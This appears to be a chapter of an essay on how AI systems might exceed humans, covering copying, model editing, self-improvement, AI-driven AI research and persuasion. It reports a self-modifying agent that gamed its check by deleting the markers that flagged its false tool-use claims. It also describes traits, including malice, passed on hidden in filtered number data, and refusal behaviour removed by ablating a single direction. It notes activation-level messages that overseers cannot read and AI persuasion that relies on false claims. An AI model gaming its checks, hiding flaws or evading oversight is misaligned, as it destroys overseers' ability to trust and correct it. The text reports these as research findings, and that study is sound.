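Suppose two copies of a model have the same weight, equal to 1. One copy's example gives a slope of 3 and the other's gives −1, so the average is 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, both copies change the weight to 0.99. They remain identical, and each has learned from both examples. Developers already train large models this way, with many groups of chips processing different text at the same time.

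The copies don't have to average their changes after every step. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let eight copies of a small language model train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The resulting model performed as well as one trained with constant averaging, and the copies communicated 500 times less.

Extra copies help less and less, though. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that the number of updates a network needs roughly follows this formula:

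updates needed ≈ minimum × (1 + B* ÷ B)

B is the number of examples that contribute to each update, and B* is a constant for each task that is larger for more complex tasks. When B equals B*, training takes twice the minimum number of updates. When B is ten times B*, it takes 1.1 times the minimum. Adding more copies can't reduce the number of updates below that minimum. Each update depends on the one before, so learning also requires a minimum number of sequential steps.

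Copies can also share recordings of what they saw and did, but Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn from them. For example, if one copy chose a treatment because of a symptom missing from the recording, another copy learning from it could conclude that the treatment suits every patient.

### Hinton's two kinds of knowledge

Geoffrey Hinton calls computation "mortal" when its knowledge works only in the hardware that learned it. The strengths of a person's synapses suit that person's neurons and wiring, so nobody could use them in another brain, and the knowledge they store is lost when the person dies. Digital weights, by contrast, work on any suitable computer.

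People therefore have to share knowledge through what they say and do, and listeners adjust their own synapses until they can say or do something similar. Machine learning has a similar method called distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described it in 2015. They noted that a network shown a picture of a BMW might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a much larger one than "carrot". The probabilities of the wrong answers show which things are alike, so a student network learns more from the full list of probabilities than from the correct label alone.

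Distillation works between networks of different designs, while averaging slopes requires copies with the same weights. Averaging can also carry far more data. An update to a trillion weights at 16 bits each contains:

10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

At 39 bits a second, the higher estimate for speech, a person would have to talk nonstop for 13,000 years to transmit the update. The network link that copies a model in 40 seconds could send it in the same time.

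The comparison greatly exaggerates how much knowledge the copies share. In 2017 Yujun Lin and colleagues compressed the updates exchanged in training by 270 to 600 times without losing accuracy, because most of the changes were too small to matter yet. Compressing by 600 times would cut the 13,000 years to 22. Their networks were much smaller, so the factor may differ for a network with a trillion weights.

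An update also can't contain more information about the world than the experience that produced it. A 10,000-word document, which takes about an hour to read aloud, contains about 50,000 bits, at five characters a word and one bit a character. When a copy reads it, the resulting update may fill 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, but nearly all of them reflect the state of the network rather than the document.

The more important difference is that a copy can receive the update without studying. A thousand copies could each spend an hour on a different problem and then all benefit from a thousand hours of work, including skills that none of them could put into words. No human organisation can do this, because each person has to spend time listening to the others.

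Bostrom's 2014 list, which AI Impacts reproduces, includes a billion copies that synchronise regularly, so that each knows what any of them learned in the previous hour. This is implausible for a system like today's because its weights can't store enough. If a trillion parameters can hold 450 gigabytes, each of a billion copies could add only 450 bytes, about a short paragraph, before the weights were full. The copies could keep far more in a shared database, but each would then have to find and read what it needed.

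### Exchanging activations instead of text

Two models that work together normally exchange text. The sender turns its activations into tokens, which discards most of the information in them, and the receiver has to process those tokens from the start. In 2025, several groups tried to avoid converting to text.

Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li paused one model partway through a forward pass, combined its activation vector with one from another model, and let the pass continue. On some tasks, this method did up to 27% better than having the models exchange text, and used less than a quarter of the computation. The method needed no extra training when the two models' activations were similar enough.

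Tianyu Fu and colleagues transferred the stored keys and values instead of text. Different models store these in different formats, so they trained a small network for each pair of models to translate one model's keys and values into a form the other could use. The receiving model was about 3–5% more accurate than when it received text, and it answered about twice as fast. Most of the tests were multiple-choice questions, and the models were small.

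In a third method, from Jiaru Zou and colleagues, several copies of one model reason in activations and pass on their whole working memory, with no training required. The copies were up to 14.6% more accurate than a single model. Compared with copies that exchanged text, they were on average only a few percent more accurate, but they wrote over 70% fewer tokens.

These gains over text are modest compared with the difference in bandwidth, and the 27% was a best case. Text may already carry most of the information one model needs to pass to another on such tasks. Exchanging activations also works best between closely related models, as Bostrom expected when he wrote that memory sharing would require standard formats. People can't read the messages, so overseers lose the main advantage written reasoning gives them.

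### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Related models can also pass traits to each other through data that seems unrelated to those traits. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told the model GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers in the required format, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

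The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The team started with a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code, and filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of a set of ordinary questions, while the comparison models did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect generally disappeared when the two models had started from different weights. It also disappeared when the numbers were put in a model's context window instead of being used to train it. The numbers therefore don't seem to contain a message that any reader could decode. A proof by Cloud and colleagues suggests why. If the teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, then training the student a small step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't move the student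 further from the teacher on the task the teacher learned. The same weights produce both the numbers and the preference for owls, so changing them to make the student's numbers more like the teacher's can also change its preferences.

The proof covers only tiny steps, but the experiments show that the effect can persist in real training. One copy in a population could therefore pass on a flaw through its ordinary work, and checking that work for bad content might not reveal the flaw.

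### Editing a trained network

Programmers can change any number in a model, so they have several ways to edit one of its beliefs, which surgeons can't do with a brain. All of these methods can have side effects.

Fine-tuning means continuing training on a small set of chosen examples. It can teach a model a style, a skill or a specialised subject, but it can also change behaviour that the examples don't mention. The malicious model in the owl study was based on work that Jan Betley and colleagues had published earlier in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes recommended harming people or said that AI should enslave humanity when asked about unrelated matters, and it gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The same code had no such effect when the examples said that the user wanted insecure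 code for a class. The model trained on the original examples had apparently learned something about the kind of character that would deceive a user.

Changing a single fact is a more precise edit. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They treated one layer's weights, W, as a lookup table in which a vector k for "Eiffel Tower" retrieves a vector Wk that leads to "Paris". The simplest edit makes k retrieve a new vector v that leads to "Rome". If k has length one, what the layer retrieves for any other vector k′ then changes by:

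(k · k′) × (v − Wk)

For an unrelated subject, the overlap k · k′ is close to zero, and hardly anything changes. A subject with an overlap of 0.5 gets half of the change, even if that was not intended. Meng and colleagues used a more careful version that protects common subjects.

Even a clean edit can leave a model's answers inconsistent. After an edit that places the tower in Rome, for example, the model should also answer that visitors pay for their tickets in Italy. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods often failed to update such related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Later researchers found that after many successive edits, models began to lose earlier edits and then general abilities.

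Steering adds a concept's direction to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In 2024 Anthropic raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering is easy to reverse, but strong steering disrupts the model's other thinking. The same year, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that an important part of a model's character can be easy to remove. In 13 open models, removing a single direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on its other abilities.

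Merging combines the weights of separate models. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned copies of one model on different tasks and subtracted the original weights from each, which left the change that each task had produced. They could then add several changes to the original:

merged weights = original + s × (change for task 1 + change for task 2 + …)

Here s is a number adjusted to get the best results. A model merged from eight image-recognition specialists kept about 91% of their accuracy. The changes interfered with each other where two tasks required moving the same weight in opposite directions.

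Merging works because the copies started from the same network. Two networks trained separately may both have a neuron that detects wheels, but in different positions, so averaging their weights position by position would ruin both neurons.

The most thorough change is to train a successor with a new architecture, new data or a better learning algorithm. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. If the algorithms behind thinking have that much room for improvement, a successor could be far more capable on the same chips. But the successor learns its abilities and goals anew, so its goals may differ from the older system's.

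### Access to the weights is not understanding

A system that can open its own file would find a trillion unlabeled numbers. Biologists could likewise read the human genome long before they knew what most of it does. According to Sotala, a mind must understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes make sense before it can modify itself directly. Neither today's models nor their developers understand the models that well. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of how it adds numbers, which suggests that a system has no special insight into its own workings.

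A system can also improve itself without understanding how it works, by making many altered copies, testing them and keeping the best. Ordinary training works much like this, except that it uses backpropagation to work out which way to change each weight. Sotala imagines thousands or even millions of copies tested over long periods.

A system that edits its own mind needs a reliable test to tell which edits help. Suppose it tries 1,000 edits, none of which has any real effect, and luck alone typically moves a test score up or down by one point. The best edit will still seem to gain about 3.2 points. If the system adopted that edit and repeated the procedure, it would record steady progress without improving. Retesting the best edit on new questions solves this problem.

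New test questions don't help if the test rewards the wrong thing. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrote its own program while the language model inside it stayed the same. Its score on a set of software problems rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked it to reduce how often it falsely claimed to have used a tool. They detected these false claims with special markers in its logs, and one version got a perfect score by removing the markers.

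Self-improvement should therefore go fastest where results are easy to check, as with the speed of a program. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, used language models to propose changes to programs and kept the ones that scored best. It made one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the whole training by 1%. Nobody has a comparable test for wise judgment or a good choice of research question. Measuring long-term success may take years, however fast the system can edit itself.

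### AI systems that do AI research

So far, AI improves AI mostly by helping with research on the next model. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs its own successor, and said the company had not reached that point.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which the research group Epoch AI created. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

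These figures show a rapid change in how the company works, but they don't measure how much faster it makes progress. Claude may lead the easier quarter of the work, and a small number of human decisions could still determine whether the rest has any value. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company's own models did the rating.

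METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called that number very uncertain.

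The result depends on the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that different analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish, now at Anthropic, defended the redactions by arguing that the details could help others go faster.

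Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because the polls were informal. A large productivity gain for individuals can produce a much smaller one for the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that once Claude wrote more code, human review of it became the bottleneck. There is no agreed way to convert individual gains into company-wide ones. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers who worked five times faster would double the pace of progress, and disputes an Anthropic estimate that implies a factor of around 40.

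### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without starting an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if people added no more researchers or chips. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. In their basic model, efficiency accelerates by itself if:

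a + b × c > 1

Each letter stands for the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%:

- a: the rate of new improvements, when efficiency rises
- b: the rate of new improvements, when AI ability rises
- c: AI ability, when efficiency rises

For example, if a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the total is 0.8. Each 1% gain in efficiency then brings only 0.8% more improvement, so growth slows unless people keep adding resources. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, b rises to 1 and the total to 1.2, and growth speeds up even if people add no more resources. In most industries that economists have studied, a alone is well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find.

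Cunningham and colleagues applied this condition to real data, measuring AI ability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the feedback to sustain itself, and estimate that each has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of 2.4 at 9%, compared with 4 at 15%. By this estimate the feedback isn't self-sustaining yet, although it has been getting stronger.

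Both numbers are rough. Published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because some cover only pretraining. The 9% rests on reports of how much AI helps engineers, a kind of evidence METR distrusts. METR's finding is compatible with the estimate, because Anthropic's progress can double in speed while the company keeps adding chips and staff. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without those additions. The two analyses are not fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR.

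The feedback could also become self-sustaining for a while and then stop. Suppose training has two parts that each cost one unit, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times cheaper cuts the total cost from 2 units to 1.1. Making it free would only cut the total to 1, so progress stalls until AI can improve the other part. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast by using the rest.

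Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow abilities that AI research needs from the broad ones that matter elsewhere in the economy. The feedback can continue even if only the narrow ones improve. A system could become extraordinarily good at making networks cheaper to train, where tests confirm every gain, while improving much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check.

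## Whether a machine could think better and not only faster

Speed, memory and copying let a system do more thinking, but not necessarily better thinking. Quality of thought is how much progress a mind makes with each step. Suppose two people have to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them in order, which takes 99 additions. The other notices that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and every other such pair come to 101, and that there are 50 pairs:

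50 × 101 = 5,050

For the numbers from 1 to a million, the first method takes 999,999 additions, while the second still takes one addition, one division and one multiplication. Someone using the first method a thousand times faster than normal would win on the short list but lose on the long one. Extra speed helps by a fixed factor, but the benefit of a better method can grow with the size of the problem.

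In 2018 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported on 1,000 chess games between AlphaZero, which taught itself the game, and Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, yet AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Its neural network was better at picking out the moves worth examining, but it also did far more arithmetic for each position than Stockfish. Better thinking at one level can come from more computation at the level below, so the quality of thinking is hard to separate completely from the amount of computation.

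### From chimpanzees to people to machines

*Superintelligence 5* summarises the two comparisons on which Bostrom bases his case for quality superintelligence, the form that thinks better regardless of speed. One compares people with other animals, and the other compares people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it.

A chimpanzee could live for a thousand years without proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Bostrom pointed out that elephants and whales have bigger brains than people, so brain size alone can't explain human abilities. Neuron counts weaken this point. In 2014 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 257 billion neurons in an elephant's brain, about three times as many as in a person's, but only 5.6 billion were in the cerebral cortex, compared with about 16 billion in a person's. Much of the difference in ability between species could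 therefore come from having more neurons in the cortex.

Bostrom's examples of missing abilities include congenital amusia. People with this condition can't recognise or hum a simple tune, although most of their other abilities are normal, and extra time doesn't help them hear the melody. Some talents therefore seem to depend on particular circuits. Bostrom suggested that there may be other possible talents that nobody has, because no human brain contains the circuits for them. *Superintelligence 5* describes dedicated software, comparable to the human visual system, for subjects that people handle with slow general reasoning. With such software, a machine might take in the structure of a large computer program as easily as a person takes in a room.

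However, people can often work around a missing circuit. Those who can't recognise faces learn to identify their friends by voice, hair or walk, though this is slower and less reliable. Mathematicians can't picture a space with ten dimensions, but they can use algebra to prove theorems about it. The examples support the idea that a machine could find some things easy that people find very hard. They are weaker evidence that it could have thoughts that people could never have.

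The comparison with chimpanzees has a different problem, because much of what people can do comes from culture. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged about two and a half. The two groups did equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees about half that. A talent for learning from others, which let people build up knowledge over thousands of generations, could explain much of the gap between a chimpanzee and an engineer. Language models already learn from accumulated human culture, so they can't repeat that jump by acquiring it again.

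The jump may also have happened only once because there was only one threshold to cross.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch made the best-known argument for a single threshold in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A pocket calculator can do only a few kinds of calculation, but a general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks minds have a similar threshold. He calls people "universal explainers" because they can invent, criticise and improve explanations without limit. On this view, people can understand anything that anyone could understand. A machine could surpass them only in speed and memory, and people could use technology to increase their own.

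The comparison with computers doesn't prove this, because someone can run a program without understanding it. In principle, a person could work out a language model's next token with pen and paper. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, this would take about 98 billion operations, or 3,100 years at one operation a second, and the person still wouldn't know why the token was the right one. Deutsch also argues that placing some truths beyond human explanation is in effect an appeal to the supernatural. But a world can be fully explicable even if some explanations are too complicated for a particular kind of mind.

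Even if Deutsch is right, the practical difference between a human and a superintelligent system could be enormous. Suppose that understanding a disease requires seeing how a hundred processes affect one another. A person who can hold about four chunks in mind would have to combine the processes into larger and larger chunks through years of study, and might die before finishing. Chess has a similar gap between what people could do in principle and what they can do in practice. The game is finite, so a patient player with enough paper and time could work out the best move in any position. No grandmaster has that much paper or time, and the best players lose to programs that run on a phone.

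### What AlphaZero knew that grandmasters did not

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) detected many human chess concepts in its activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not have.

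They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it chose with worse ones that it had considered. They then looked for a direction v in activation space that was more strongly present all along the chosen continuation:

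make the sum of |vᵢ| as small as possible, while v · (activations on the chosen line) ≥ v · (activations on the worse line) at every step

Keeping the sum small pushes most entries of v to zero, so v represents one idea rather than a mixture of many.

Most of the directions this method found were useless, either because people already knew the concept or because it applied to only one position. So the team tested whether each concept could help a weaker player. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. In one set of tests, brief training on a concept improved the weaker version by the same amount as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training would have.

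A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and recorded the activations. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, and those from human games along 7,857. The team kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than those from human games did. This removed another 27.1%.

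Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters. An earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The paper reports their scores without names:

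| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in front of the king. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Players conventionally value a queen at nine points and the other two pieces at six together, so this looks like a bad trade. Grandmasters knew every part of the idea, including provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but the combination surprised them.

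The grandmasters had more trouble with a concept that involved playing for space while a pawn behind. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in another puzzle afterwards. In these positions, AlphaZero did not rush to win the pawn back or bring its king to safety, which players learn to do early. Schut and colleagues suspect that learning such rules narrows the moves people consider. AlphaZero also learned by playing an opponent as strong as itself, and nothing in its training rewarded quick wins. People have limited energy and play opponents who make mistakes, so they often choose a simpler move over the best one.

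The experiment was small and had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, although players at this level do so anyway. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's choice, and players sometimes mentioned that move before rejecting it.

Still, the results are decent evidence that a machine can develop useful concepts that experts lack, and that people can learn some of them. They don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The team looked only for concepts that a single direction can represent and that a weaker network could learn from a few examples, so the search favoured teachable ones. The pupils were also among the best players in the world. A grandmaster who learned every concept would still lose to AlphaZero, because applying a concept often takes more calculation than a person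 can do during a game.

### The abstraction barrier

Chess has fixed rules, and a program can practise it millions of times. Genewein and colleagues discuss why forming new concepts about the physical world may be much harder for machines. They call this possible obstacle the abstraction barrier and credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner.

Language models learn mostly from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force, gene and inflation. The models may become extremely good at combining these concepts without being able to create others that are as important. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a present-day model on as much text as now, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation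 and electromagnetism. If today's models are also unable to create new concepts of this importance, their superhuman results may come entirely from speed and memory, and their rapid progress on tests may slow once they have mastered what people know.

The thought experiment is less damaging than it seems, because no individual in 1600 could have worked out general relativity either. The theory depended on three centuries of mathematics, instruments and measurements. A fair test would give the model telescopes, laboratories and a way to keep what it learned. Genewein and colleagues partly accept this. They suggest a system could overcome the barrier by forming concepts from raw sensor data and testing them through experiments. The system would then have to wait for chemical reactions and living organisms, so it could not form such concepts as fast as its processors run.

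Lerchner also argues that only a being with experiences can connect symbols to reality. The practical question doesn't depend on this claim about consciousness. If a system came up with a concept that let scientists predict something they couldn't before, the concept would be useful whether or not the system experienced anything.

Some of what existing networks do counts against the strong claim that machines can only rearrange human concepts. Language models add numbers by rotating them around circles, a method they did not copy from school textbooks. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and recorded them in its own shorthand. AlphaZero went further and formed chess concepts that were new to experts. But its programmers had told it what the pieces were and how they moved, whereas Newton had to decide which quantities to measure, and that was a large part of his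 problem. These examples therefore don't show that a machine could have invented the concept of force.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for new concepts because it requires no laboratory. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) announced that an unreleased system had solved a problem open for roughly 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

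A much simpler equation shows how such a "blow-up" can happen. If a quantity y starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its own square, then:

y = 1 ÷ (1 − t)

The function 1/(1 − t) reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it has no finite value at t = 1. Friction in a fluid resists such runaway growth, but nobody knew whether it always prevents it. OpenAI's proof describes a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* (2026).

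Mathematicians generally believe the proof is correct. OpenAI published a version in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the Lean code compiled as expected, and that this persuaded the field. Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, so people have to do that. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it. Its rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and OpenAI has said it won't claim the money.

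Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a blow-up for the "forced" problem, in which an outside force also pushes the fluid. The institute's official wording allows a smooth force in a proof of breakdown, so such a proof would answer the prize question, but it would leave open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

It is much less clear whether the proof contains a new idea. The proof is 166 pages long, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it doesn't indicate which parts are important and which are routine. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting, but that mathematicians can't learn much from it as it stands. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields Medallist, said people had found it very hard to gain any understanding from it. The proof may contain a powerful new concept that nobody has recognised yet, or it may apply known techniques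 in enormous detail.

People were also already close to a solution. Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, said everyone expected this to be the next Millennium problem solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on a closely related problem with AI tools, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster believes OpenAI learned of their approach, but OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026), reports that rumours about the proof's origins were circulating before the announcement. Until someone settles this dispute, nobody can say with confidence how much of the central idea came from the machine.

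The amount of work makes it harder still to credit better thinking. International Business Times reports that about 10,000 agents spent 88 hours on the problem:

10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours

That is a hundred years without a break, or 440 years of full-time work for one person. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take a person more than 700 years to read at 250 words a minute. A large group of competent mathematicians with four centuries of combined working time might have solved the problem too. But the agents also had to tell promising approaches from hopeless ones, or they would have produced only failed attempts.

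Besides the Navier–Stokes result, Genewein and colleagues also list hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, a proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are. These claims are at different stages of checking. If they hold up, they will show that AI systems can solve a range of problems that specialists could not. It would be better evidence of new concepts if mathematicians used an idea from one of these proofs to solve problems that the machine never worked on. That could take years, and researchers may first have to extract the ideas, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero.

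### Persuading people

Researchers can measure whether an argument changes people's minds, though no program can check its persuasiveness the way Lean checks a proof. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The researchers also slowed the AI down, making this one of the few experiments that separate speed from quality.

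In the main experiments, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for doing well, but the AI still changed opinions more than they did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, which helped them a little, if at all.

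Finally, the researchers made the AI write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about as long before sending them:

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed-down AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

When restricted to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across all groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

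So the AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come from how much it could write rather than from better arguments or a deeper understanding of people. But a system that argues as well as a coached champion at the same writing speed is already thinking at an expert level by this measure, and it can have thousands of such conversations at once. Hackenburg and colleagues used models older than GPT-6 Astra and tested only written conversations between strangers. When they contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

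In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a slowed-down AI here, so it is unclear whether speed explains this larger gap.

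## Which advantages would matter most

A machine that thinks a hundred times faster than a person, or runs as ten thousand copies, will rarely get a hundred or ten thousand times as much done. Tasks vary in how easily they can be divided among copies, and some have to wait for events in the outside world however fast the machine thinks.

### More copies

Economists who study research often assume that output grows with a power of the number of researchers, as Charles Jones did in a 1995 model of economic growth. For N copies of an AI system, the formula is:

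output = output of one copy × N^λ

| λ | Output of 10,000 copies, compared with one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times |
| 0.25 | 10 times |

Ten thousand copies that each translate a different book come close to λ = 1. Research probably has a lower λ, because copies try the same ideas, wait for one another's results and spend time communicating. If every copy talks to every other, 10 copies form 45 pairs and 10,000 copies form about 50 million.

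In 1975 the software engineer Frederick Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem for AI agents that build applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and in larger teams the extra coordination outweighed the savings. Token use doesn't measure speed or quality, so a larger team might still finish sooner or do better work.

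Nobody has measured λ for thousands of copies of a highly capable system. λ may also change as a project adds workers, since the first ten could each add a full share while the thousandth adds almost nothing.

### More speed

Amdahl's law, which earlier gave the speedup from faster writing, also applies to a whole project. Let f be the share of the original time that goes to waiting on the world, for a chemical reaction or a customer's reply, and let s be the increase in thinking speed:

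speedup = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

If faster thinking can't shorten a fraction f of a project's time, and f is 0.2, then thinking 100 times faster completes the project 4.8 times as fast. Thinking 10,000 times faster raises this only to 4.998, and no speed can raise it above 1/f, which is 5.

The formula assumes that waiting time stays the same, and measures only how soon one project ends. A fast mind could run a hundred projects at once, working on one while it waits for another, so its yearly output could grow by much more than a factor of five.

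Better judgment can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. Suppose a project takes a person 80 weeks of thinking and 20 weeks of waiting for ten two-week experiments. A machine that thinks a hundred times faster but runs the same experiments finishes in 20.8 weeks. If it chooses experiments well enough to need only four, it finishes in 8.8 weeks, about 11 times as fast as the person.

The choice of test can matter much more than this. Someone looking for one faulty part among 1,000 needs about 500 tests on average if they test the parts one at a time, but only ten if they can test groups and halve the suspects each time. A team with 1,000 test rigs could also check every part at once, so equipment can replace some judgment, provided that somebody already has a list of suspects.

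### The slow corporation

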